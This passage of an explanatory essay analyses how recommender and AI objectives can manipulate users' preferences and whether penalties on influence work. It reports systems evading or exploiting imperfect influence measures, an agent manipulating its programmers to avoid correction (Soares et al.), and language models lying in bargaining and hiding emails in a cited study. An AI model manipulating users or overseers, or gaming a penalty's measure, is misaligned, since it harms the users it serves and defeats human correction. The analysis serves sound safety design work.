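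*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for much the same reasons as the earlier work. It penalizes only negative effects, which the agent identifies by estimating the value of different situations. A recommender built this way could leave the woodworker's hobby alone, but its estimates would have to rank some preferences above others.

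### Whether natural change is a good standard

Carroll and colleagues conceded in 2022 that a system trained only to stay close to people's initial preferences would act to keep those preferences static. They described adding the comparison with natural change as a hedge. A designer who relies on natural change has to estimate it and argue that it is a good standard.

Estimating natural change requires defining what counts as the system doing nothing. A feed could show posts in order of date, show them at random or show an empty page, and each would affect people differently. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations, but in the earlier example with cats and gardening, random posts made a user's interests more even. Suppose someone would have looked for more and more chess videos on her own. Compared with random posts, a feed that shows her chess appears to narrow her tastes, and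 it can lower its penalty by hiding the chess. A poor estimate of natural change therefore also leads to interference.

Even a perfect estimate of how people would have changed on their own doesn't establish that those changes would be good for them. People left to themselves take up hobbies, but they also fall for scams and start drinking too much. Carroll and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that basing an objective on natural change means giving up on helping people do better than they would have alone.

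A defender of penalties can reply that the size of a penalty limits how hard the system will work to keep someone the same. If the penalty for a changed opinion is 0.4 clicks, the system will give up at most 0.4 clicks to prevent the change. It won't hide videos that a user loves, because it would lose more clicks than that. But it may hide woodworking videos from a user who would enjoy cat videos almost as much, because it would lose very few clicks by substituting them. How much a penalty freezes people therefore depends on how small the designer can make it.

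### Whether a penalty invites evasion

In 2015, Soares and colleagues considered an agent that believes its programmers meant to give it a different goal and that they may still correct the mistake. The agent gains by convincing them that its present goal is the right one. The programmers could penalize deception and manipulation, but the agent would still gain from convincing them, so the penalty would encourage it to look for "exotic ways" of affecting their beliefs that fell outside the definition of deception.

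Soares and colleagues object to an agent searching for ways around a penalty, even if it finds none, because the programmers would have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer a design in which the agent never has the incentive that the penalty is meant to counter.

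Their concern was about agents smarter than people, but results from less capable systems give some reason to share it. In the training experiment with user feedback, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A designer can reduce the incentive to evade a penalty on influence by starting with an indifferent objective and then adding the penalty. Under an indifferent objective, the system no longer earns clicks by changing people, so finding an unmeasured way to change them brings no reward in itself.

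The panda example can show how much difference this makes. Use the version in which 55 percent of users click the first panda post and then change their opinion. The designer charges 4 clicks per changed opinion on the ordinary objective, or 0.4 on the indifferent one, and either is enough to make the system prefer cats. Now add posts about otters, which win people over just as pandas do. For some reason, the designer's measure of opinion misses the change entirely. (The otters are an illustration.)

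| Posts | Chance of a click on the first post | Ordinary objective with penalty | Indifferent objective with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.50 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Pandas | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.941 |
| Otters, if less popular than cats at first | 0.45 | 2.250 | 0.803 |
| Otters, if more popular than cats at first | 0.52 | 2.600 | 1.042 |

If otters start out less popular than cats, the ordinary system still shows otters, as Soares and colleagues would predict, because it has found influence that increases clicks and that the penalty misses. The indifferent system shows cats, because most of the otters' clicks come from changed opinions and it gets no credit for those.

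If otters start out slightly more popular than cats, both systems show otters. The indifferent system doesn't benefit from the change in opinion, but it does benefit from the gap in the measure, which lets it show a popular post without being penalized for the influence. So the toaster argument still applies even with the original incentive removed, though with much less force. A system that got pandas past the measure could gain 1.781 clicks per user under the ordinary objective and 0.192 under the indifferent one.

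The designer also has to protect the measure of influence from the system. If she surveys users about their opinions, the system can lower its penalty by changing their answers. She could instead use a fixed model to predict how much each post influences people, which would remove the reward for changing survey answers. The system could still exploit the model's mistakes, as it does with the otters.

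All this assumes the indifferent objective works. If the system's model has learned a stand-in for the protected variable, as in Armstrong and Gorman's weapon example, the manipulation can continue. Adding a penalty to such a system would put it in the position Soares and colleagues described. One participant in the discussion of the example prefers to say that these designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

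### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty makes the system choose cats if it costs more than the extra clicks from pandas. The smallest sufficient penalty per changed opinion is therefore

λ = (panda score − cat score) / share of users who change their opinion

This is (2.750 − 0.969) / 0.55 = 3.24 clicks for the ordinary objective and (1.161 − 0.969) / 0.55 = 0.35 clicks for the indifferent objective.

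Suppose the designer's measure detects only half of the changed opinions. The system is then penalized for 27.5 percent of users instead of 55 percent, so both penalties have to double.

| Objective | Extra clicks from pandas | Smallest penalty if the measure detects every change | Smallest penalty if it detects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.781 | 3.24 | 6.48 |
| Indifferent | 0.192 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

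In proportional terms, indifference doesn't make the penalty any less sensitive to this kind of error. A designer who had set the penalty at 4 for the ordinary objective, or 0.4 for the indifferent one, would have a system that showed pandas.

An indifferent objective needs a smaller penalty for the same safety margin. With a penalty of 1 click, the system prefers cats even if the measure detects only 35 percent of changed opinions. The ordinary objective needs a penalty of about 9.3 clicks for the same protection. The system would then give up as many as nine clicks to stop one person from changing her mind, even if the change would have been good for her. Removing the motive to influence people before adding a penalty therefore also helps answer the objection that penalties freeze people.

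These figures assume that the measure misses the same share of influence for every kind of post. But the system is penalized only for measured influence, so it will favor posts whose influence the measure tends to miss. A measure that detects half of all changes on average might detect only a tenth of those caused by the posts the system shows. The smallest penalties would then be 32 clicks and 3.5 clicks. A designer should therefore test her measure on the posts that a penalized system chooses, because a random sample would overstate how much of their influence it detects.

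### Penalties stated in a prompt

A developer who uses somebody else's language model may be unable to change its training reward, and might instead tell it about a penalty. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) provides some evidence on this approach from 13,590 runs with six models. The runs varied in what the instructions allowed, what the model stood to gain and how much manipulation would help it succeed.

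In a bargaining task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. Each copy had a private true value and could get more tokens by exaggerating. The payoff rule subtracted an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating the value. With a penalty of 80, lying broke even when the two true values were furthest apart, and with a penalty of 250 it was never profitable. The five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying at 250, while Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first, barely changed its behavior.

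In four other tasks, the incentive was only a sentence in the prompt. For example, a model playing a seller was told it would earn 100 points per sale, but nothing else in the task changed. On average, these sentences had little effect on manipulation. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive doesn't ensure that a model will act on it, and that developers have to change the reward or the structure of the task.

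This supports building a penalty into the payoff, but less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The sentences offered credit for success rather than threatening a penalty for manipulation, so the experiment didn't directly test a penalty stated in words. The models also learned about the bargaining penalty from their prompt, not from training. They may have responded because the rule gave them an exact number to calculate with.

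The averages also obscure differences between models and tasks. When models sorted someone's email and could hide messages on certain topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded clearly to the stated incentive, while the other four hardly did. In a sixth task, a committee choosing between candidates, the stated incentive did increase bias. Zaman and colleagues treat that incentive as part of the task's structure in their discussion, but list it as verbal in their methods description.

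Direct instructions sometimes worked better than stated incentives. When prompted never to let a message's topic affect how they handled it, five of the six models hid messages less than 6 percent of the time, while Llama did so about 20 percent of the time. A developer who can only write prompts would probably do better to prohibit particular behavior than to tell the model how it will be scored.

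A model's record on one task also barely predicted its record on another. The average correlation between the models' rankings on different tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A penalty that works in a sales conversation therefore needs another test before anyone relies on it in a feed.

### Whose preferences should count

A penalty can also be so strict that it makes the system useless. To study this, Carroll and colleagues developed a framework for objectives when people's preferences change. Standard methods assume one fixed reward function, which is a rule for scoring what happens. In their dynamic-reward framework, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change her θ.

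The same event can then have several scores. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

By one definition, an objective gives an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would under an inaction policy, where the system always does nothing. This definition is broader than the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects.

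They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each event | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Invites influence that makes her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Invites influence even more strongly |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her preferences in or change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can still influence her, and gives up on improving on natural change |
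| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Can still influence her, and someone has to choose the set |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, with no influence allowed | Often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

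ParetoUD is limited to unambiguously desirable policies, meaning those that none of the person's possible selves would rank below inaction. Among these, it searches for one that can't be replaced by another to benefit one possible self without making a different one worse off.

Real-time reward goes wrong in the example of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, because he doesn't want it. Each later piece scores 100, because by then he does, so the system converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the later gains eventually outweigh the one-time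 loss.

The final-reward objective can favor converting Bob even when the system plans only a short way ahead, because his converted self judges everything, including the conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it.

Initial reward can also change people, though it looks like a safe alternative. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it, because it still scores everything by his original ambition. Regularly retraining the system on a person's current preferences may not help, because if the system has already locked those preferences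 in, the person may just repeat them.

Six of the eight objectives can therefore lead to unwanted influence, and the other two can prevent the system from doing anything. Path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty both fall under the natural shifts reward, so on this analysis they aren't too cautious to use, but they can still lead to unwanted influence.

The comparison doesn't include a simple penalty on the distance between a person's preferences and a baseline. When the penalty's weight λ is zero, the objective is the table's real-time reward, and as λ grows it approaches the table's constrained version, which allows no influence. In Bob's case, converting him over ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing earns zero, the penalty must exceed 800 to protect him.

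However, no value of λ can separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, Bob might dread physiotherapy, valuing each session at −100, but value it at 100 once he has started. A penalty large enough to protect him from conspiracy theories would also keep him from physiotherapy.

They conclude that designers must either build systems that add value only where nobody could object, which favors inaction, or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about making these judgments, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. They also suggest that designers consider whether to build a system at all if it would have no unambiguously good action available.

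### How much caution a modest penalty causes

A penalty doesn't have to be large enough to stop all influence. Suppose that another user also clicks cat posts half the time but has a 70 percent chance of clicking a first woodworking video. If she clicks it, she takes up the hobby and clicks every later one. With her tastes held fixed, five woodworking videos score 1.941, against 0.969 for cats. The ordinary objective scores them at 3.5. The table gives the range of penalties that would stop the system from showing pandas to the first user while still letting it show woodworking to the second. (The figures extend the earlier example.)

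| Objective | If the measure detects every change | If it detects half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 to 3.62 | 6.48 to 7.23 |
| Indifferent | 0.35 to 1.39 | 0.70 to 2.78 |

With the indifferent objective, any penalty between 0.70 and 1.39 works for both levels of accuracy, whereas with the ordinary objective the workable range is narrow and no single penalty works for both. A designer who adds a penalty to the indifferent objective can therefore be quite wrong about how accurate her measure is without converting people to pandas or depriving them of woodworking.

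The penalty allows the woodworking videos because this user, as she is now, is much more likely to click on them than on cat videos, not because the hobby is good for her. If the videos with the 70 percent chance promoted extremism instead, the same penalty would allow them and still block the panda videos. To block extremist content, the designer would need either a separate rule against it or a larger penalty, which would also block the woodworking videos.
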